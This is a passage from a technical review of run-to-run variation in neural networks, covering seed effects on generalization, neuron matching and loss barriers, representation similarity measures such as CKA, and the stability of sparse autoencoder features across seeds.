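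Lower loss went with better generalization, but only weakly (a correlation of −0.41). Two of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were good, and a random selection of 27 would include one or two. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the networks from the point in pretraining where each first reached a common loss value. Their scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, and their ranking was mostly the same as after full pretraining. Accuracy on new examples of the fine-tuning task, without mixing the groups, was also a weak predictor of generalization, since its median was 0.89 and many runs that did well on it failed the mixed test.

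Across 43 randomly chosen networks, each fine-tuned ten times, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in scores, more than the fine-tuning seed did.

Models trained with different recipes can also reach the same loss but behave differently. *Nexus* (2026) compares two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust the weights, on a model with a billion parameters. The average loss was 1.818 with both, but average accuracy on later tasks was 22.4% with one and 24.1% with the other. Accuracy varied less between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.6 points, although each optimizer had only three runs and the runs shared a data order. The seed is therefore not always the main reason that models with equal loss behave differently.

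### Transferring a representation

Yang and Park suspected that the decisive difference was in the networks' representations of the cities (the internal activations each city produces). They tested this by changing the representations directly.

First, they added each city's true coordinates to the network's activations throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. This raised accuracy on the mixed test from 0.17 to 0.90. When the coordinates were shuffled, so that each city consistently had the wrong ones, accuracy stayed at 0.17. The benefit came from correct geography, not just from giving each city a distinct label. This shows that a good representation is enough to raise accuracy, but not that it explains the differences between ordinary runs.

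For that, they copied a representation from one run to another. They continued pretraining a poor network with an extra loss term, the squared distance between its fifth-layer activations and those of one of the best networks. They kept this term during fine-tuning. Two poor networks that had scored below 0.10 rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Using a poor network's own earlier activations as the target did not have this effect.

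Yang and Park also trained the same poor networks to match the good network's next-token probabilities, but this did not work either. Their agreement with the good network on the most likely token rose from 81% to 83–84%, while their scores on the mixed test stayed at 0.07. Two networks can give nearly the same outputs on the pretraining text even when only one has a representation that supports the new task.

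This is good evidence that the representation is a cause, but probably not the only one. The improved networks still scored just below the cut-off for a good run and far below the 0.90 achieved with true coordinates. Across 274 donors, the recipient's score correlated with the donor's own score when fine-tuning was prevented from changing the donor's representation much (0.70). But in a smaller experiment, the correlation with donors' scores after ordinary fine-tuning was −0.21. Yang and Park's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning can reshape a representation, so a network can have a useful one and still score badly.

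They could not identify which property of a representation makes it good. Simple geometric summaries barely predicted the scores. A linear readout of the answer, taken before any fine-tuning, predicted them better. The top tenth of runs by this measure included 7 of the 15 good runs but missed the other 8.

In simpler tasks, internal activity can be more informative. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to recognize correctly nested brackets, using data on which just counting the brackets worked equally well. All reached at least 99% accuracy. Attention patterns on this data usually predicted which networks would respect nesting on new inputs. Disabling some of the attention heads with these patterns made a network follow the nesting rule more closely, so a feature can predict behaviour without producing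 it.

Yang and Park partly replicated their results in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters. They taught the models which city each of 400 invented people lived in and which country each city was in. For 240 of the people, the training text also included questions about which country they lived in. They then tested the models on the same question about the other 160, which required combining two facts.

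| Model | Range over ten pretraining seeds | Weak run, ordinary fine-tuning | Same run with a strong run's representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21–0.32 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Pythia-410M, first weak run | 0.30–0.54 | 0.28 | 0.47–0.56 |
| Pythia-410M, second weak run | 0.30–0.54 | 0.37 | 0.48–0.55 |

The first column uses one fine-tuning run per seed and the others average over four, so 0.28 can lie outside the range. The last column is for copying at deep layers. Copying at earlier layers added little or nothing beyond the effect of pulling the weak run towards its own activations.

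The transfer works in real language models, at least on this task. The rarity of good runs has not been replicated. The best Pythia seed scored less than twice as high as the worst, while the scores of the 278 small networks differed by a factor of seven. Ten seeds are also too few to reliably find an outcome that occurs in one run out of twenty.

### The variance of a yes-or-no outcome

For an outcome with probability p, coded as 1 for success and 0 for failure, the relative variance is (1 − p)/p, as it was for the presence of a feature. For good runs in the city experiment, p is 15/278, so the relative variance is 263/15, or about 17.5, and the standard deviation is more than four times the mean.

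The result depends heavily on the cut-off for success. The table applies the formula to three cut-offs in that experiment and to an example from *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026). In that example, 20 training runs of the same recipe differed in whether a simple readout could recover a variable from the network's activations. Nine runs crossed a threshold fixed in advance, and none landed in a band around it.

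| Outcome | p | Variance, p(1 − p) | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| City test, at least 0.40 | 1.1% | 0.01 | 92 |
| City test, at least 0.30 | 5.4% | 0.05 | 17.5 |
| City test, above 0.205 | 22% | 0.17 | 3.5 |
| Variable recoverable | 45% | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Hypothetical | 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Most runs can agree even when the relative variance is large. At p = 5.4%, two random runs have the same outcome 90% of the time, because both usually fail. At p = 45%, they match only about half the time, although the relative variance is much lower. The relative variance also depends on which outcome we code as 1. If we chose failure instead of success, its value at p = 5.4% would drop from 17.5 to 0.06. It is therefore best to report p alongside the relative variance.

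The raw scores in the city experiment also vary far less than the yes-or-no version suggests. Their standard deviation between pretraining seeds was 0.036 in the random sample of 43. If the mean was about 0.15, which is close to the median in the equal-loss experiment, their relative variance was about 0.06.

The 1/N law does not apply, though, to an outcome that really is yes or no, because success is a single event for the whole network rather than a sum of many nearly independent parts. A larger network lowers the relative variance only if it raises p, as it did for counting, and p has to reach 99% before the relative variance falls to 0.01.

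Until then, the mean over runs may not describe any individual run. At size 4 in the made-up example, the mean is 54, but every run scores 0 or 90. Training more runs would estimate the mean more precisely, but no network would score 54.

The mean can move in the opposite direction from the successful runs. In the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that widening the networks first lowered mean accuracy and then raised it, while runs above 50% accuracy improved steadily with width. The mean dipped because the share of runs that succeeded fell and then recovered as the networks widened.

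## Comparing neurons and whole representations between runs

Behavioural tests can show that two runs differ, but not which parts of the networks differ. That requires comparing their neurons and activations. Because of permutation symmetry, two runs that learned the same things can have matching neurons in a different order. The comparison first has to remove these differences in order, or the two runs could look completely different.

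### One-to-one matching

The usual remedy is to pair each unit of run A with a unit of run B so that the total similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. A common measure of similarity is the correlation between two units' activations over many inputs. Here are made-up correlations for a layer of three units:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
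| A3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If we match the highest value first, we pair A1 with B1 (0.9) and then A3 with B3 (0.6). That leaves A2 with B2 (0.3), for a total of 1.8. Pairing A1 with B2 (0.8), A2 with B1 (0.8) and A3 with B3 (0.6) instead gives 2.2, the highest possible total.

Trying every matching is impractical for larger layers, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without doing so. It first turns similarities into costs, for example by subtracting each from 0.9, the largest value in the table. It then subtracts the smallest cost in each row from that row, and the smallest remaining cost in each column from that column:

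| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

These subtractions lower the cost of every matching by the same amount, because every matching uses each row and each column exactly once. No remaining cost is negative, so a matching made entirely of zeros has the lowest possible total. A2 has its only zero at B1, which leaves B2 for A1 and B3 for A3. In larger tables the zeros may not allow a complete matching at first, so the algorithm shifts costs between rows and columns until they do. The running time grows roughly as the cube of the number of units, which is manageable for layers with thousands of units.

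One-to-one matching gives every unit a partner, even if no good one exists. The alternative is to match each unit to the most similar unit in the other run, which allows several units to share a partner. A1 and A2 would then both match B1, and the average similarity would rise from 0.73 to 0.77 even though B2 would have no match.

### Averaging the weights of two runs

Averaging two networks' weights is a good test of whether a matching has worked. Suppose two copies of the two-unit student have both learned the teacher perfectly, but with the roles of their units swapped. Averaging their weights makes every unit the same blend of the two teacher units. By the error formula, the averaged student has an error of 0.020, which is higher than the 0.012 on the symmetric plateau. If we swap the second student's units before averaging, the error is zero.

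For larger networks, researchers measure the loss along the straight line between two sets of weights, A and B. The loss barrier is

barrier = max over λ of loss((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½ [loss(A) + loss(B)]

where λ runs from 0 to 1. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most networks found by ordinary training have no barrier between them once their units are suitably renumbered.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) tested this in *Git Re-Basin*. One of their methods matches units by their activations, one layer at a time. Another matches them by their weights and needs no data, but it is harder to do exactly, because reordering the units in one layer also rearranges the weights going into the next. So they matched one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeated this until the match stopped improving.

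Matching removed the barrier for simple networks trained on MNIST, and the averaged network had a lower test loss than either original network. On CIFAR-10, it removed the barrier only for very wide networks, which were 16 or 32 times wider than the usual version according to *Mode Combinability* (2023). Later work relaxed another condition, on how the networks normalize their activations. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%.

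A barrier can remain even when two runs learned the same things, because the search may have missed a good numbering of the neurons. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 10^55,109 equivalent numberings. A zero barrier doesn't prove that every unit has an exact counterpart. If the neurons of a very wide network are random draws from one distribution, as the theory predicts, most neurons in one run will have a fairly similar neuron in the other. Matching should therefore get easier with width even if each neuron's role depends on the seed.

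Matching more than two runs in separate pairs can give inconsistent results. Unit 5 in run A might match unit 9 in B, which matches unit 2 in C, which matches unit 7 in A. *C²M³* (2024) reports that renumbering a network from A to B to C and back to A with Git Re-Basin did not return it to its original state. The paper proposes matching all the runs jointly, which guarantees consistency. Saying that "the same neuron" appears in ten runs requires either guaranteed consistency or comparing every run with one reference run.

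Renumbering is not enough to match transformers. Each layer adds its output to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers read. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that we can rotate this list and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing the network's function. Some models first need their normalization steps rewritten in an equivalent form. Between two small GPT-2-style models they trained, the barrier was 4.35 without matching, 1.58 with renumbering alone, and 0.41 with rotations as well. For small image transformers on CIFAR-10, rotations eliminated the barrier.

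Li and Shen (2026) extended this to larger models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. For Pythia-1B, the barrier was 4.60 without matching and 4.75 after matching by weights. A barrier of 4.60 means that the blended model gives the correct token about a hundredth of the probability that its parents do. When Li and Shen adjusted rotations and similar transformations to minimize the blended model's loss, the barrier fell to 0.23, which means the blended model gives the correct token about a fifth less probability than its parents do. That is still far more than the roughly 0.01 by which the loss usually varies between seeds. The barrier also remained low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B, so success does not depend on size alone.

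### Individual neurons

In *Convergent Learning*, which introduced that term, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether separately trained networks learn the same features. They trained four image classifiers from different random initial weights, all with accuracies between 58.6% and 58.9%, and correlated their units' activations over the ImageNet validation images.

In the first layer, the best-matched units had correlations near 1, making them almost exact counterparts. The worst-matched had correlations near 0.3 and seemed to exist in only one network. The average match was best in the first layer and worst in the fourth. Measuring similarity by mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, gave much the same pairs.

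For some units, the one-to-one match was much worse than the best match. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of units for the same group of features. If one network represents faces with six units and another with five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated unit. The other network may therefore still represent the information carried by a unit that has no counterpart.

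Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared language models on a much larger scale in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They used five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seeds and recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four.

The best of tens of thousands of correlations will be fairly high even if neurons do not correspond at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the activations within each layer of the other model, which is approximately a rotation. This keeps the layer's information but destroys whatever is special about individual neurons. The score for a neuron is its excess correlation:

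excess = average over the other models of (best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a mixed one)

They called a neuron universal if its excess exceeded 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M, and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, another responds to medical text, and others respond to words that begin with a particular letter. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights and to activate rarely.

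Some of the 95 to 99% of neurons that miss the cut-off may still have close counterparts in other runs. For example, a neuron with a best correlation of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.35 has a close partner but misses the cut-off. Gurnee and colleagues say that no threshold is correct in principle, and the choice greatly changes the percentage. In the GPT-2 small models studied in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), 11.3% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6.

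Gurnee and colleagues found that how well a neuron matched depended little on which other run they compared it with. On average, a neuron's correlation with its closest match was only 0.05 higher in the best-matching run than in the worst-matching run (0.1 higher for universal neurons). Neurons therefore seem to differ in how reliably they recur, as dictionary features do. But four comparison runs are too few to show that any one neuron appears in nearly every run.

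Nandan and colleagues also studied when universal neurons appear. They examined five GPT-2 small models 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through training, using 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.6% and then 5.7%. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. Most of them must therefore have formed in the first quarter of training.

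The researchers set the outputs of universal neurons to zero, which raised the loss and substantially changed the models' predictions, especially when the neurons were in the first layer. They report that removing all the non-universal neurons had little effect. If so, these models could lose about 94% of their neurons with almost no harm, which is hard to believe. The experiment needs to be repeated, removing equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons matched for activity and weight size, because universal neurons tend to have larger weights.

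### Groups of neurons

The same information can recur across runs even if individual neurons do not. Li and colleagues found that groups of units in different networks span similar low-dimensional spaces but use different axes within them. One test for this is to predict one network's activations from all of another's.

In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) compared 20 image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. They divided each layer's activity into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them, and used linear regression to predict each component from the other networks. Prediction scores were near zero for most of the 36,596 components and close to 1 for a small minority. Counting components exaggerates the disagreement, though, because a direction along which activity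 barely varies counts as much as one that accounts for most of the layer's variation.

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) compared three kinds of mapping between seeds in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*:

- A permutation only renumbers the units.
- A Procrustes mapping can also rotate or reflect the whole space, but keeps all distances the same.
- A linear mapping can stretch and mix the activations as well.

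In convolutional image networks, Procrustes mappings aligned two runs nearly as well as linear mappings did. Permutations did worse, and their scores fell further when one network was randomly rotated. Across the layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, permutation scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.79 before the rotation and from 0.14 to 0.74 after it. So individual neurons in these networks do correspond between runs, but much of the permutation score would remain even if they didn't. In vision transformers, Kapoor and colleagues found no comparable advantage for the original axes.

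### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the kernels of two layers, without fitting any mapping:

1. Subtract each unit's average activation over all the inputs.
2. For inputs i and j, multiply each unit's two activations and add the products over all units. Call the result K_ij in run A and L_ij in run B.
3. Compare the two tables:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

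where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. The result is 1 if the tables are proportional. Renumbering the units, rotating the activations or multiplying them all by one constant has no effect on CKA, and the two layers can have different numbers of units.

Directions with large variation dominate the CKA score. In the earlier example of a layer that represents language and tone, suppose activations vary three times as much along the language direction as along the tone direction. A second run that represents language in the same way, but not tone, would have a CKA of 0.994 with the first. If activations varied equally along both directions, the score would be 0.71. A CKA close to 1 is therefore little evidence that a rare or weakly active feature recurs.

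Untrained networks can also have high similarity scores. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. Similar architectures process the same text in similar ways from the start, and training made these models less alike. Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all the alignment between image networks arose in the first epoch, long before accuracy stopped improving. They attribute the alignment mostly to the images and the architecture rather than to the final solution of the task.

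### Do better models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a much broader claim, that models' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the models improve. Part of the evidence is that vision and language models agree more about which items are close together as the models get larger. If such different models converge, models trained with the same recipe but different seeds presumably should too.

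Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) reply in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity measures rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. For CKA, the problem is width. If two layers of width d contain independent random numbers, their expected CKA on n inputs is approximately

d/(n + d).

Gröger and colleagues used 1,024 image-caption pairs, with ratios of width to number of inputs from 0.19 to 8. The formula gives baselines of 0.16 and 0.89 at those extremes. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so their baseline is lower, but it still rises with width.

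Model depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score tends to be larger by chance.

The proposed correction is to repeatedly shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their images, recompute the score each time, and find the value τ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, each shuffled score must also be a maximum over layers.

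After calibration, the correlation between CKA and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 across 204 pairs of models, and CKA showed no systematic increase with model size. But the correlation stayed near 0.85 for another measure, mutual nearest neighbours, which is the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. The share expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever the width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They say this refines the original hypothesis rather than refuting it.

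*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the two measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. CKA compares the sizes of similarities across the whole dataset, whereas the nearest-neighbour measure compares which inputs are grouped together in small neighbourhoods. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), that study therefore also compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs. Models' trees also overlapped more as model size grew, but the trend was weaker when the links had to have similar lengths as well. Agreement about structure may therefore extend beyond small neighbourhoods, even though agreement about distances does not.

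All of these studies compare different models, but the width problem also applies to seeds, because testing for self-averaging means comparing runs at several sizes. With 1,024 inputs, the formula gives a baseline of 0.11 for layers 128 units wide and 0.50 for layers 1,024 wide. Raw CKA between seeds could therefore rise with size even if the runs were no more alike. Using many more inputs than units reduces the problem, and calibrating the scores corrects for it.

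### Rotated coordinates

A neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear function to a single number, which ties its role to one axis, but nothing similar ties features in the residual stream to particular axes. Two runs could therefore learn the same arrangement of points in the residual stream, but rotated relative to each other. The distances between points would be identical and CKA would be 1, but the direction for "French" in one run would mean something else in the other.

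The orthogonal Procrustes method corrects for this by finding the rotation (or reflection) that brings one run's activations as close as possible to the other's on the same inputs. The best rotation can be computed exactly, but in 512 dimensions it has 130,816 free parameters, so researchers should fit it on some inputs and test it on others.

Jordan McCann, an independent researcher, studied such rotations in a forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, and a paper, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (both 2026). McCann took an SAE trained on one Pythia-70M run and applied it to eight runs with other seeds. In most layers, it reconstructed their activations worse than predicting the average would. After McCann fitted one rotation for each pair of runs at each layer, the SAE explained 85 to 99% of the variance.

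The rotations also looked random. The squared distance between a rotation matrix and the identity matrix (no rotation) is 2d − 2 × (the sum of the rotation matrix's diagonal entries). For a random rotation that sum is close to zero, so with d = 512 the distance should be about √1,024 = 32. The average was 31.99. The angles of rotation were also spread evenly around the circle, as expected for a random rotation. McCann ruled out a mere renumbering of the coordinates, which could pass both tests, by measuring the distance from each rotation to the nearest renumbering. That distance was 29.6, almost as large as the distance to the identity.

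For several reasons, these results are tentative:

- Eight rotations per layer are far too few to show that all directions are equally likely in so large a space.
- Random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 94 to 98% on the same reconstruction test. A rotation could therefore score well by aligning the main directions of variation, without aligning individual features.
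- McCann also reports that the dictionary directions of different runs matched with an average cosine above 0.9 before any rotation. A random rotation in 512 dimensions would leave almost every direction nearly perpendicular to its original position, so this is hard to reconcile with the main claim. Using the same seed for all the SAEs might explain it.
- The largest model tested has 70 million parameters.

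Independent work supports the more modest claim that runs differ by large rotations. Theus and colleagues also found that the rotation that best aligned two transformers' weights had nearly evenly spread angles. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted a single rotation between language models trained separately on different languages. In the best layers, the closest match to a rotated activation was the correct translation about 98% of the time for English with French and 99% for English with Russian. This suggests that much of the geometry recurs between runs, whether or not the rotations are exactly random.

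### What each measure can hide

Each measure ignores some differences between runs, so the same two runs can count as nearly identical or mostly different.

| Measure | Differences it ignores | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 5 compared with unit 5 | None | Units that agree but have different numbers |
| One-to-one matching | Numbering of units | Features that runs divide among different numbers of units |
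| Best match for each unit | Numbering, and several units sharing a partner | Units in the other run that nothing matches |
| Loss barrier after matching | Numbering, and rotation if allowed | Which units differ, and whether the search missed a better matching |
| Procrustes | Rotation and reflection | Whether individual neurons correspond |
| Linear regression | Any linear mapping, including stretching | Whether a feature is strong in one run and faint in the other |
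| CKA | Rotation, reflection and overall scale | Missing features that cause little variation, and a chance baseline that rises with width |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Any change that keeps the same inputs closest | Different distances, and differences between distant groups of inputs |

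## Comparing the features found by sparse autoencoders

A whole-layer score such as CKA can be high even when one run lacks a feature that the other has, and most neurons have no clear counterpart in other runs. Sparse autoencoders produce a list of directions that researchers can compare one by one. But the list also depends on the autoencoder's seed, so most studies keep the network fixed and retrain only the autoencoder.

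### Equations and loss

Let h be the list of d activations that a layer produces for one token. An SAE with F features computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z holds one number per feature, the strength with which that feature is active. Each feature has a row in W_enc, which determines what it responds to, and a column in W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction ĥ. The two b terms are constant offsets. The function σ removes negative values and helps to keep most entries of z at zero. Training minimizes

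loss = |h − ĥ|² + α × penalty(z)

averaged over many tokens, where α sets how much sparsity counts.

SAE types differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. A ReLU SAE only replaces negative values with zero, so it needs a penalty, usually the sum of the entries of z (the L1 penalty). A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature.

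A sparse autoencoder can lower its L1 penalty without making z any sparser. Halving every entry of z and doubling every column of W_dec gives the same reconstruction at half the penalty. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each column at 1.

### Counting matches

Comparing two dictionaries trained on the same network takes four steps:

1. Scale every column of W_dec to length 1.
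2. Calculate the cosine between each direction in one dictionary and each direction in the other.
3. Match the features, either one-to-one or by giving each feature its most similar counterpart.
4. Count the pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7.

The choice in step 3 matters little here, since Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same set of matched features with both methods. The counting rule matters more. Paulo and Belrose also match the encoder rows, and they call a feature shared only if both matchings pick the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, instead average the cosine over all matched pairs. Their best dictionaries for Pythia-160M scored 0.80, which does not mean that 80% of features recurred. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports an average best cosine, the share of features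 above 0.7 and the stricter shared count.

How high would the cosines be by chance? For two random directions in d dimensions, the cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 768. The largest of F such cosines is about

√(2 ln F / d).

For 16,384 features this gives 0.16, slightly above the typical value of about 0.14. A cosine of 0.7 is 19 standard deviations from zero, so random directions would essentially never match.

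Real directions are not spread so evenly, however. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, grouped activations from Pythia-160M into clusters and found an average cosine of 0.36 between the cluster centres. Nearly all of this came from a component common to all activations, since subtracting the mean activation reduced the average to 0.002. A dictionary whose directions stay close to the mean activation would therefore seem more reproducible than it is.

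A network with random weights is a more demanding control. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on an untrained GPT-2, far fewer features recurred than when they used the trained model. Automatically written descriptions of the untrained model's features could still score well, so a high-scoring description is poor evidence that a feature will recur.

### Whether matched features do the same job

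A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two features that similar can still have real differences. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) compared the effects of matched features in image models. Li subtracted one feature's contribution from a layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the feature's match from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

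Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used dictionaries whose directions had stayed random. The pairs include poor matches, so these figures do not show how many close matches fail.

The same comparison at the edited layer has a simple formula:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the features' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose two features are active on the same tokens and equally strongly, so that ρ and r are both 1. A direction cosine of 0.7 then gives an error of 0.6, well above the limit of 0.25. Passing requires a cosine of at least 0.875. Using this error to predict the result at the output was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in Li's first set of test images. A pair can therefore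 easily count as a match at 0.7 without being interchangeable.

### Dictionary size

Paulo and Belrose found the 42% overlap on Pythia-160M with dictionaries of 32,768 features, and the 30% overlap on Llama 3 8B with dictionaries of 131,072. Some of the features that appeared in only one of the nine Pythia dictionaries would probably remain unmatched even with more runs. The share of these features fell more and more slowly as Paulo and Belrose added dictionaries, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero.

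Overlap between seeds fell when the dictionary had more features or when more of them could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Overlap was also higher for ReLU dictionaries than for TopK dictionaries.

A larger dictionary can have a lower percentage of recurring features without having fewer of them, because it has more features in total. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose a theory of what larger dictionaries add, which assumes that a model represents each text as a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very large fixed set. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data and the sparsity, a dictionary too small to hold all of these features still recovers the most common ones, and a larger dictionary recovers more of them. The theorem guarantees this for only a fraction of the dictionary, and that fraction shrinks as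 the dictionary grows, so a large remainder could still vary between seeds. The theory also predicts that features found by small dictionaries should persist in larger ones. In two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. This test compared sizes rather than seeds, so it does not show how the share of features that recurs across seeds changes with size.

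Wiseman and Domany tested self-averaging by enlarging the magnet itself. Here the dictionary grew but the network stayed the same, which is more like measuring the same magnet more finely. The lower overlap between larger dictionaries therefore doesn't show a failure of self-averaging.

A proper test would compare networks of several sizes, which requires choosing a dictionary size for each. If the dictionary size were fixed, the larger networks would get relatively coarse dictionaries. Scaling it in proportion to network width would make the effects of network size and dictionary size hard to separate. Paulo and Belrose's low figure for Llama 3 8B has this problem, because both the model and the dictionary were larger than for Pythia. One alternative would be to choose dictionaries that reconstruct each network's activations equally well.

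The overall share of features that recur may vary little between runs, even if it is hard to predict which ones will. If each of 16,384 features recurred independently of the others, the standard deviation of the share would be at most 0.4 percentage points. Features that compete to represent the same activations probably don't recur independently, so the real figure could be larger.

### Features that almost always or almost never recur

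To measure how often each feature recurs, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. The dictionaries saw the data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. For each feature in one reference dictionary, the researchers calculated a reappearance rate, which is the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a match. A feature found in all 95 has a true rate of at least 97%, with 95% confidence.

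The average reappearance rate was about 0.75. If every feature had that chance of recurring, nearly all the measured rates would lie between 0.66 and 0.84. Instead, 52% of features had a rate of at least 0.95 ("stable"), and 10% had a rate of at most 0.05 ("unstable"). The remaining 38% of the dictionary fell between these extremes, though Gerasimov and colleagues describe such features as relatively few. Many features therefore do recur in some runs and not in others.

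The proportions depend on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62% | 3.4% |

The ReLU dictionary has far fewer unstable features than the first TopK dictionary and reconstructs activations about equally well, but it uses nearly three times as many active features.

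Song and colleagues found the opposite for TopK, which was among the most consistent types in their experiments. They chose the settings that gave each type its highest consistency and averaged over all features. Their ReLU dictionaries had many rarely active features, which lowered the average. Brzozowski and Chung also mention differences in the number of "dead" features, which are never active, as a possible reason for the disagreement. The ranking of SAE types may therefore depend on whether researchers count features that are rarely or never active.

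To find out how much the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off randomly chosen stable or unstable features and measured how much worse the dictionary reconstructed GPT-2's activations. They also put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured the change in its next-token loss. They switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%. Switching off the unstable features still did much less harm.

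This is good evidence that unstable features matter less on average, even after accounting for how rarely they are active. An individual unstable feature could still be essential in a rare kind of text while barely affecting the average.

Unstable features also respond to spelling or punctuation more often than stable ones do, judging by their automatic descriptions. The word "substring" appeared in the descriptions of 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, whereas "phrase" appeared for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones.

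### One region, two dictionaries

A feature may fail to recur because the other dictionary divides the same part of activation space differently. Suppose some activations vary equally in all directions within a ten-dimensional region. Since z cannot be negative, an SAE can cover the region with twenty features, one for each end of ten perpendicular axes. Rotating the axes gives another twenty features that reconstruct the activations equally well and are just as sparse on average, so which set the SAE learns depends on the seed.

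If two dictionaries cover the same ten-dimensional region but their axes are random, the best match for a feature has an average cosine of about 0.61, and only about one feature in six reaches 0.7. Matching would make the dictionaries look mostly different, even though they cover exactly the same region. The average is much higher than the chance level of 0.16 for the full 768 dimensions because directions have less room to differ in ten dimensions. Two different features can therefore have a moderately high cosine just because their dictionaries cover the same region.

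The ambiguity depends on the activations being spread evenly. If every activation in the region lay along one of the ten original axes, only those axes would describe each activation with a single active feature, so the pressure towards sparsity would favour them.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of such regions in GPT-2. Most unstable features in one dictionary had no match in the others, but the space they occupied was largely the same. The main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other dictionaries. A classifier trained to recognize unstable features by their directions in one dictionary worked almost as well on another.

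That space is fairly large, though. By a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions effectively uses, the unstable features used 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap a great deal, so comparisons that use only the few strongest directions are more convincing.

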